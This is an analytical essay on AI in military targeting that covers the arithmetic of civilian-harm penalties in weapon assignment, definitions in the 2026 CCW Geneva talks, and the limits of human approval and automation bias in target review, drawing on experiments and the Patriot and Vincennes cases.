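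The most troubling task to give software is deciding who counts as a target. Software might score everyone in a district on how closely they resemble known fighters, and list everyone who scores above a threshold.

Assigning weapons is harder to distinguish from choosing targets than it seems. In a textbook case, a commander has approved two targets and has one weapon left. Target A has an expected military value of 8 and 5 expected civilian deaths. Target B has a value of 5.6 and no expected civilian deaths. Software that maximizes military value assigns the weapon to A.

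Now let the software subtract a penalty, *w*, for each expected civilian death:

score = military value − *w* × expected civilian deaths

A scores 8 − 5*w* and B always scores 5.6. The scores are equal when 5*w* = 2.4, or *w* = 0.48. Above that value, the software picks B.

| Target | Score with no penalty | Score at *w* = 0.3 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| B | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

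At *w* = 0.3, the software would still choose the target where five people are likely to die, even though its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it takes civilian deaths into account. The person who set *w*, perhaps an engineer who did so months earlier and had never heard of either target, made much of that choice. The officer on duty may see only a recommendation to strike A.

Even when *w* is set well, the choice of target still depends on the other numbers, which are judgments too. At *w* = 0.6 the software should pick B. But if it underestimates the deaths at A as 3, A's score rises to 6.2 and the weapon goes to A instead. The same happens if an analyst decides that A is worth 9, which gives it a score of 6.

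The law also differs from this formula. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so if five deaths would be excessive for A's military value, A should be excluded whatever its score. If both attacks are proportionate, a further rule applies to states that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. A commander could argue either way about whether 8 and 5.6 are similar, and choosing a value for *w* does not settle it.

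A ban would have to name the quantity that software may not maximize. A ban on maximizing enemy casualties would not cover this software, because it maximizes military value. If the ban named harm to the enemy, a developer could subtract a token penalty for harm to civilians and claim to be maximizing something else. The drafters could instead ban maximizing any score that rises with damage to the enemy, whatever else goes into it. But that would also outlaw the version with *w* set at 10, which would choose B here and might be more careful than many officers.

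The ban would also have to specify which decision it covers. A rule against software deciding who counts as a target would not apply to this case, because a person had approved both A and B. A rule against software assigning weapons would apply, but it would also stop a ship's computer from dividing its interceptors among incoming missiles. A workable ban might forbid software from adding people to a target list by maximizing a score. For weapon assignment, requiring a named officer to set *w* and answer for it would probably do more good than a ban.

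### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Whether a future CCW agreement could cover such software depends on how the agreement defines a lethal autonomous weapon system. Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements describes one as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without an operator intervening.

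Before the group adopted the paragraph, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that delegations understood the test to be what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. An army therefore could not take a weapon outside the definition by promising to use it cautiously. The Altius drone from the first section would probably count because it can carry out a whole mission by itself, even if its users always require an operator to approve each attack.

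The chair also addressed the phrase "specific group of targets", which causes trouble in the American directive. In Geneva it means a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the machine decides which objects belong to it, the weapon is still autonomous. The commander's hunting drone therefore falls within the definition. The Geneva wording leaves open what happens when a chosen formation scatters and the drones have to search for its members.

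The word "lethal" caused a separate argument. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records a September 2025 objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The capability test partly answers this objection, because a drone that has only ever destroyed empty radar stations is still covered if it could kill someone.

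The final wording may cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, contrasts a launcher, which a missile needs in order to fire, with a weather station that only sends useful data. The earlier wording excluded the weather station, but Sari argues that under the final wording, any sensor or analysis program that could supply data for an autonomous attack might count as part of the weapon. In a network where different sensors supply the data each time, nobody could say in advance what the weapon consists of. States might then have to conduct formal legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

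The chair answered that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids a term that delegations interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same, with some reason, since components can operate together without anyone having designed them to.

Even on the broadest reading, paragraph 25 does not cover much targeting software. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote that an earlier draft would not cover decision-support systems, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The final text still applies only if the combination can attack without a human operator. It probably does not apply to a program that ranks targets if an officer must approve each one before a crew can fire, but it probably does if the same program is connected directly to a drone that can attack by itself. The software in the worked example could therefore be covered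 in one setup and not in another, although its arithmetic would be identical.

### What the Geneva talks settled

The experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. On 3 September 2026, the day before they finished, the chair removed a prohibition. It would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

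The chair explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. The paragraph now numbered 34 takes its language from the CCW's preamble, which every party has already accepted. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia had wanted the text to address the risk that exported weapons would end up in the wrong hands. The deletion matters because a ban on making or selling a weapon could apply years before a war, while a ban on use applies once the war has started, when a state is least inclined to give up a weapon it has paid for.

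Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text refers to duties each state already has. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

Countries then bargained for two months over the next mandate. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

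Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 accepted it as a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98. The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, a looser standard than the headline suggests.

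But the CCW decides by consensus, and the opponents included states that build these weapons. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (Reuters, in The News International, 2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel.

Russia set out its position in September at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that people must control these weapons, but wants each state to choose how. The first claim is correct, and paragraphs 31 and 32 lend it some support, since they forbid little that was legal before. The claim is a weaker answer to the Red Cross's proposals, which are meant to forbid more than the law does now.

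At the Review Conference the United States argued for voluntary norms. It has long maintained that autonomy can make attacks more accurate, and a treaty drafted today could outlaw a weapon that would spare civilians ten years from now. Governments can revise voluntary norms faster than a treaty. The states that matter most may also agree to them, whereas a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would mainly bind countries with few such weapons. But a state can also abandon a voluntary norm quickly, and is most likely to do so in a war it is losing.

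At the preparatory meeting, Austria argued for a treaty, in the form of a protocol that separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons. It thought more discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week, and it warned that without common rules each state would apply the law in its own way. Türkiye's statement illustrates that warning. Türkiye had joined the same consensus as Austria, but it read the elements Austria wanted to build a treaty on as a description of existing duties. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it thought the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made.

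The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that it gave the experts' group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether that will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay to a ban on weapons that target people. When the drafting ends, the group will recommend a legal form, and any of the CCW's 128 parties will again be able to block a binding protocol.

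## What a person's approval guarantees

Governments disagree about most bans, but nearly everyone agrees that a person should approve any nuclear launch. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that they are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, and Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false and did not pass it to his superiors.

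Petrov had advantages that an officer approving targets on a screen may lack. He had an independent reason to doubt the computer, because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles it showed. He also had a few minutes to think, and he could keep quiet, though at some risk to himself.

### Four premises

The argument for human approval assumes that the person sees what matters about the target, has time to assess it, judges it better than the machine or at least independently of it, and is free to refuse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list for civilian AI, in which an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. The last condition is a useful addition because an officer may be free to refuse a bad target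 but not care enough to do it.

An officer who approves a strike from headquarters usually sees a file about the target, perhaps with some images, a location and a label. If the file is wrong, reading it carefully may not reveal the error. According to Keating, outdated data probably led to the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A reviewer who had only the same data would have had little reason to object. When reviewers have no information beyond the file, their approval guarantees only that the attack matches it.

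A reviewer who has time can check beyond the file by asking for a newer image or calling a nearby unit. With only a few seconds, a reviewer can catch only obvious errors, such as coordinates in the wrong country. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an American advocacy group, argues that short decision windows and the speed of machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. How far this has happened in war is disputed, and Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls the idea that people approved American strikes on Iran in seconds a misunderstanding. Even when a reviewer has too little time to check properly, requiring approval still creates a short pause.

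The premise about judgment assumes both that the reviewer is skilled and that their judgment is independent of the software's, and either can be true without the other. A reviewer who is worse than the software on average can still improve the result if the two make mistakes about different targets. A reviewer who is better than the software may add nothing if they see its verdict first, because their approval may then only repeat its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then notices mainly the evidence that fits it. Making people form their own view before they see the score seems to reduce this effect, although they like the system less.

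If nobody can realistically refuse, approval only records who gave it. Refusal requires a reject button that works and someone who acts on it. The burden of refusing also matters. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output stand because they cannot explain their objection well. An officer with a vague sense that a building looks wrong is in that position. Lack of choice may also affect how people see the job. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash.

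### How many wrong targets get through

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For target approval, that means counting the errors a reviewer lets through.

Suppose software proposes *N* targets and a share *e* of them is wrong. A reviewer rejects each wrong target with probability *d* and each right one with probability *f*. Then

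wrong targets approved = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

right targets approved = *N* × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*)

The table applies this to 1,000 proposals, 10% of which are wrong. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | No review | Careful reviewer (*d* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1) | Hurried reviewer (*d* = 0.1, *f* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Right targets approved | 900 | 810 | 882 |
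| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 3.6% | 9.3% |

A person approved every target in the last column, yet the result is hardly better than with no review. The careful reviewer does much better but also rejects 90 legitimate targets. A commander who saw 160 rejections, more than half of them mistaken, might well tell the reviewer to be less strict.

That instruction could let many more wrong targets through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, to measure how well people tell good cases from bad ones separately from how much evidence they demand before deciding. If the careful reviewer kept the same skill but became as reluctant to reject targets as the hurried one, *f* would fall to 0.02. Under the theory's usual assumptions, *d* would fall to about 0.4, and 60 wrong targets would get through instead of 30. More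 training in reading images would not fix this, because the officers' reluctance comes from what they expect to happen if they reject a target.

Under the formula, review lowers the share of wrong targets only if *d* is greater than *f*, meaning that the reviewer rejects wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. A reviewer who decided each proposal by tossing a coin would halve the number of wrong attacks, but 10% of the remaining attacks would still be wrong.

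The quality of the software can matter more than the reviewer. If only 2% of the software's proposals were wrong, the hurried reviewer would approve 18 wrong targets, fewer than the careful reviewer approves when 10% are wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the reverse case, in which the software was poor and human review made a large difference. Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. When no person was involved, 93% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them.

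If the two groups of Michigan cases were otherwise alike, which the figures do not establish, 930 of every 1,000 accusations would have been false before review and 70 true. To reduce the false share to 44%, reviewers who kept all 70 true accusations would have had to throw out about 875 false ones, or 94% of them. Even with such excellent reviewing, nearly half of the people still accused would have been innocent.

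### Workload and second opinions

Ten reviewers working eight hours without breaks or meetings have 4,800 minutes between them. That gives them 48 minutes per target if the software proposes 100 targets, and 4.8 minutes if it proposes 1,000. The larger number is realistic. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, said the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day with a human still in the loop.

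Restoring the 48 minutes would take 100 reviewers, but armies buy software such as Maven partly to need fewer people.

Errors can therefore grow faster than the workload. If reviewers approve 3 wrong targets when they check 100 proposals carefully and 90 when they hurry through 1,000, a tenfold increase in proposals leads the army to attack thirty times as many wrong targets.

The reviewers could divide their time unequally, spending two minutes on each of 900 easy targets, such as radars on a known air base, and half an hour on each of the other 100. This is sensible if the targets are sorted correctly. But if the software also does the sorting, a school that it has labelled as a barracks with high confidence will get only two minutes of review.

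A second reviewer catches fewer of the first's mistakes when both rely on the same false information. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of wrong targets. If their errors are independent, together they miss 30% of 30%, which is 9%. If the same false information misleads both, they miss the same targets, and the figure stays at 30%. Real cases probably fall in between. For example, if 20 of every 100 wrong targets would fool anyone who read the file, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the other 80, each alone misses 30 and together they miss about 21.

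A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows how many people one false report can reach. During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The military began planning to intercept the ship, but an analyst working with AI had misidentified the cargo. Keating writes that military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. The account comes from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

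Any number of officers could have approved that operation because of one analyst's mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. The case also offers some support for human checks, since somebody stopped the boarding. But nobody has made public how the error was found, so it is hard to say what kind of check caught it.

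Adding a second reviewer has drawbacks too. With the same ten people and 1,000 targets, reviewing each target twice halves the time for each review to 2.4 minutes. If either reviewer can veto a target and their mistakes are independent, the share of correct targets they reject rises from 10% to 19%. The second review is more likely to be worth these drawbacks if the second person uses a different source, such as a new drone image, and does not know what the first person decided.

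### Does approval excuse bad software?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents on civilian uses such as criminal sentencing and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, even when they have the authority to overrule the software.

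Green's second objection follows from the first. When people worry that an algorithm makes mistakes, an agency promises that a person will check the output. The promise makes the algorithm acceptable enough to adopt, but the person cannot reliably catch the mistakes, so they continue. When a mistake does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system are more responsible than the detectives who trusted it.

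Green also finds a contradiction in the demand for oversight. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to correct the predictions. An army faces the same problem if it buys targeting software because it outperforms analysts, then assures the public that analysts will catch the software's mistakes. Analysts can still help, because someone who is worse at finding rocket launchers in 10,000 images may know that the building in one of them reopened as a clinic last month. But the army would have to show that its analysts have that kind of knowledge and time to use it.

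The criticism is still relevant. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

Green would keep people in decisions but require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The justification would have to include experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Agencies would then need approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green would forbid some uses however good the oversight was.

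An army could carry out the experimental part by slipping known wrong targets into an exercise, at a realistic pace and with realistic files, and measuring *d* and *f* for its own officers. Public approval is harder, because publishing the results would reveal to an enemy which decoys work. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is a partial substitute, but it does not cover software that only recommends targets.

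The main reply to Green is that approval has uses besides catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a person in the loop, and several do not require the person to be more accurate than the machine. One is to add friction. If a person must decide on every attack, there can be no more attacks in a day than the available people can process, and the delay gives new information time to arrive. A person can also give reasons for a decision, which investigators can later compare with the evidence, and can refuse an order that the software would carry out. Refusal matters most when the order itself is criminal, because a commander who needs hundreds of approvals must get hundreds of people to go along.

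These benefits are real, but an army can easily lose them. Commanders want to remove friction when they are losing, and a log that records the click but not what was on the screen is of little use. Crootof and colleagues also describe a "stand-in" role, in which the person is there mainly to show that something has been done about the risks of automation, and they suspect that it is common. The reply therefore gives a good reason to keep human approval, which Green would mostly accept, but it does not justify using approval in place of testing the software.

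### What follows from "a person approved it"

If an army truthfully reports that a person approved every target, then by definition a person acted before each attack and no weapon chose its target entirely by itself. This excludes weapons like the Harpy. Approval does not guarantee that the person knew anything about the target beyond what was in the file.

Approval reduces errors only when reviewers can tell wrong targets from right ones and are willing to reject the wrong ones. Correct identification doesn't guarantee that an attack is lawful, because an attack on a real rocket launcher can still be disproportionate if there is a crowded clinic beside it. A reviewer who is excellent at spotting mislabelled targets might never receive an estimate of who is in the clinic.

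Approval also identifies someone to blame, though not always fairly. Crootof and colleagues think a person in the loop might legitimately bear responsibility if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. These are nearly the same as the four premises, so it is fair to blame the approver under much the same conditions that make approval a useful safeguard. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control when people are given responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. An officer with 4.8 minutes and an outdated file may be in that position, even though the log records who approved the strike.

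## Why people defer to machine recommendations

The hurried reviewer in the earlier example rejected only one wrong target in ten. Lack of time could explain that, but so could automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Under a 2025 draft of the CCW elements, states should mitigate this bias. Experiments suggest that soldiers and cadets also ignore good advice from machines, sometimes more often than they accept bad advice.

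### Bias, complacency and sensible trust

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has mislabelled as a rocket launcher. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. If the software has no record of a clinic next to the target, an officer who relies on it may never look for one.

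Neither error has to come from bias. An officer who has stopped paying attention would overlook the clinic with or without software. An officer may also defer because the software is better at the job. Suppose an officer working alone classifies 80% of vehicles correctly as military or civilian, the software classifies 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23% of all vehicles, with the software right on 19% (0.95 × 0.2) and the officer right on 4% (0.05 × 0.8). An officer who always defers to the software will be right 95% of the time instead of 80%.

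Deferring to the software is sensible, and calling it bias would be unfair unless the officer ignored evidence against the software or could easily have looked for some. But the officer was there to catch the 4% of cases the software gets wrong, and an officer who always defers catches none of them.

More accurate software can make people check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

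The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgment. A reviewer who ignores a correct warning that a building is a school can do as much harm as one who believes a false label.

### Students, pilots and the public

In an experiment from the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues asked 80 student volunteers to fly a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid and half had only their instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the aid failed, the volunteers who had it responded far less often than those with only instruments.

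Both groups faced the same events, so the experiment could separate bias from complacency. If the students had just been inattentive, the group without the aid should have missed the events too. *Automation*, an account of this research, concludes that the omission errors came from having the aid. It also reports that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked, so its overall value depended on how often it failed.

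Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that they were likely to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. An officer who sincerely tells an investigator that they checked a target could be making the same mistake. Experience does not necessarily help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study by Mosier in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

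Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested deference in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomized whether its advice was correct.

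Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew somewhat more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. But the differences are fairly small, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

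In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

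Training may not explain the whole gap between the cadets and the public. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in deference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar.

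The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. That figure may be too high. The researchers say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, which should be about half of those with AI advice. But they count 516 cadet trials, about as many as they would have if they had included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If they did, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who already had the right answer and no reason to change it.

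### Decisions to shoot

Experiments on decisions to kill have produced very different results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one image again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's responses were random.

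In the first experiment, 135 people initially answered correctly 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%.

In an Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to play the gunner of a remotely operated weapon and decide whether to shoot a person in a short video (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some videos carried labels like those of image-recognition software. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions.

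This result is less reassuring than it seems. In one set of videos, the cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

The difference probably depends largely on how much people could check for themselves. The Australian cadets could see what the person was holding, while Holbrook's participants had only a brief memory to check the robot's answer against. The participants who kept their answers had started out more confident (66% on average) than those who deferred to the robot (49%). An officer who knows a target only from a file is probably more like Holbrook's participants than the cadets.

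The largest of these military experiments, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract posted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they found no automation bias. Participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from software than from a human intelligence officer, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. Giving them more detail removed the difference.

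These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever software proposes. But comparing approval rates only shows which adviser people prefer and doesn't measure whether they can tell wrong targets from right ones.

Advice can also sway moral judgments, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 49% of the cadets with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. The study had no group without an adviser, so some cadets may have changed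 their answers simply because the researchers asked again.

### From the laboratory to trained crews

The West Point results suggest that findings from the public may exaggerate how often officers would follow bad advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly argues that civilian studies of lay people doing unfamiliar tasks reveal little about how experts use AI. It also cites a review that found too little reliance on AI more often than too much. But it mentions physicians who changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion, so expertise does not always prevent people from following bad advice.

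Surveys of officers are less useful here because they record attitudes, which may not predict what the same officers would do when a screen showed a target and a countdown. Lushenko (2026), for example, found in *AI, trust, and the war room* that officers at US war colleges trusted AI more when it was precise, under some human control and used for non-lethal purposes.

All these experiments also lack the months of use in which a crew sees a system give good advice thousands of times. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. If consistent accuracy makes people check less, laboratory results may understate how much crews defer in the field. But crews in the field also fear killing the wrong person, which no simulation can fully reproduce, and that fear may make them defer less.

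A language model's output may be harder to check than an aircraft label. An intelligence summary might contain a dozen claims, each of which has to be checked against a different source. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that the versatility of language models allows overreliance to spread into many more areas of life.

### Patriot and Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems with similar functions. Each can leave people to identify aircraft, identify threats itself but let people decide whether to fire, or fire automatically unless someone stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used them.

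During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, but it failed to. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". The board criticised how the Army operated the system and found that its procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission.

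The Army preferred to run the Patriot air defence system in automatic mode because it was faster, and guidance from 2002 made that mode the default. Critics said training relied on rote drills instead of teaching operators to exercise judgment. Patriot had also seemed to work well in the 1991 Gulf War. One researcher concluded that its operators had learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

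In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target, which would have satisfied a human-in-the-loop rule. Blaming the operators' psychology also understates the Army's responsibility. Kahn and colleagues point out in the West Point paper that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault.

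The Navy taught its crews to be more sceptical. On AEGIS ships, several sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people.

The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that AEGIS had worked correctly and showed a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military aircraft. Navy investigators said that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

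The Vincennes crew relied on their system too little and the Patriot crews relied on theirs too much. These two disasters show that distrusting a machine is different from being cautious about firing, though they cannot show which service's approach is safer overall. A 1991 Navy training manual, for example, warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might malfunction, but also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

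### What might reduce deference

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the usual remedies into those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand how reliable the system is.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission) but no less likely to miss events the system had not flagged (errors of omission). Two-person crews made no fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. For target review, this suggests that training might stop an officer from believing a false label but not from overlooking an unlisted clinic.

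Training takes crews away from other work, and a short course may not be enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with a little knowledge of AI followed it most, although this correlation does not show what a course would do. Repeated warnings could also lead crews to ignore correct advice, as may have happened in Australia. Telling people they will have to answer for mistakes does not seem to be a substitute for training. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

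Displaying the software's uncertainty could help reviewers decide which targets need more attention. The West Point cadets responded to similar information, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets' extra trust was misplaced. A displayed probability of 95% is useful only if about 95% of such targets are correctly identified, including when the enemy uses decoys. Even if the probabilities are accurate, reviewers who reject everything below a cutoff will lose some real targets. If they reject ten targets marked 60%, they will avoid about four errors but lose about six real targets.

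Explanations take time to read, and those that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's (2025) research review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, for the finding that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made people as willing to approve strikes on the software's advice as on a human's, which is an improvement only if the extra strikes are lawful.

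Another remedy is to require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the software's. Sterz and colleagues reported some benefit from this, but it cannot be enough on its own. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most still deferred when the robot disagreed. Reviewers also need their own evidence. Recording judgments first makes disagreements visible, so an army could send those targets for a second review. However, reviewers must decide twice on every target, and some will stick to a wrong first answer and reject a real target.

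Armies could also slip known false targets into the daily list, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. None of the experiments above tested this, but it should keep reviewers alert, because people check less when automation is always accurate. It would also give a rough measure of how often reviewers catch false targets. If they caught 14 of 20, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

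Adding 20 false targets to a list of 1,000 would take up about 2% of the reviewers' time. A bigger problem might be that reviewers reject real targets because they suspect a test. The army would also need a reliable way to keep any false target that a reviewer approved from reaching a crew.

The evidence for a time floor, a minimum period for reviewing each target, is weak. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with worse images, so the effect of time alone is unclear. More time also helps only if reviewers have something to check. Holbrook's participants could study the picture for as long as they liked before their first answer, and most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed.

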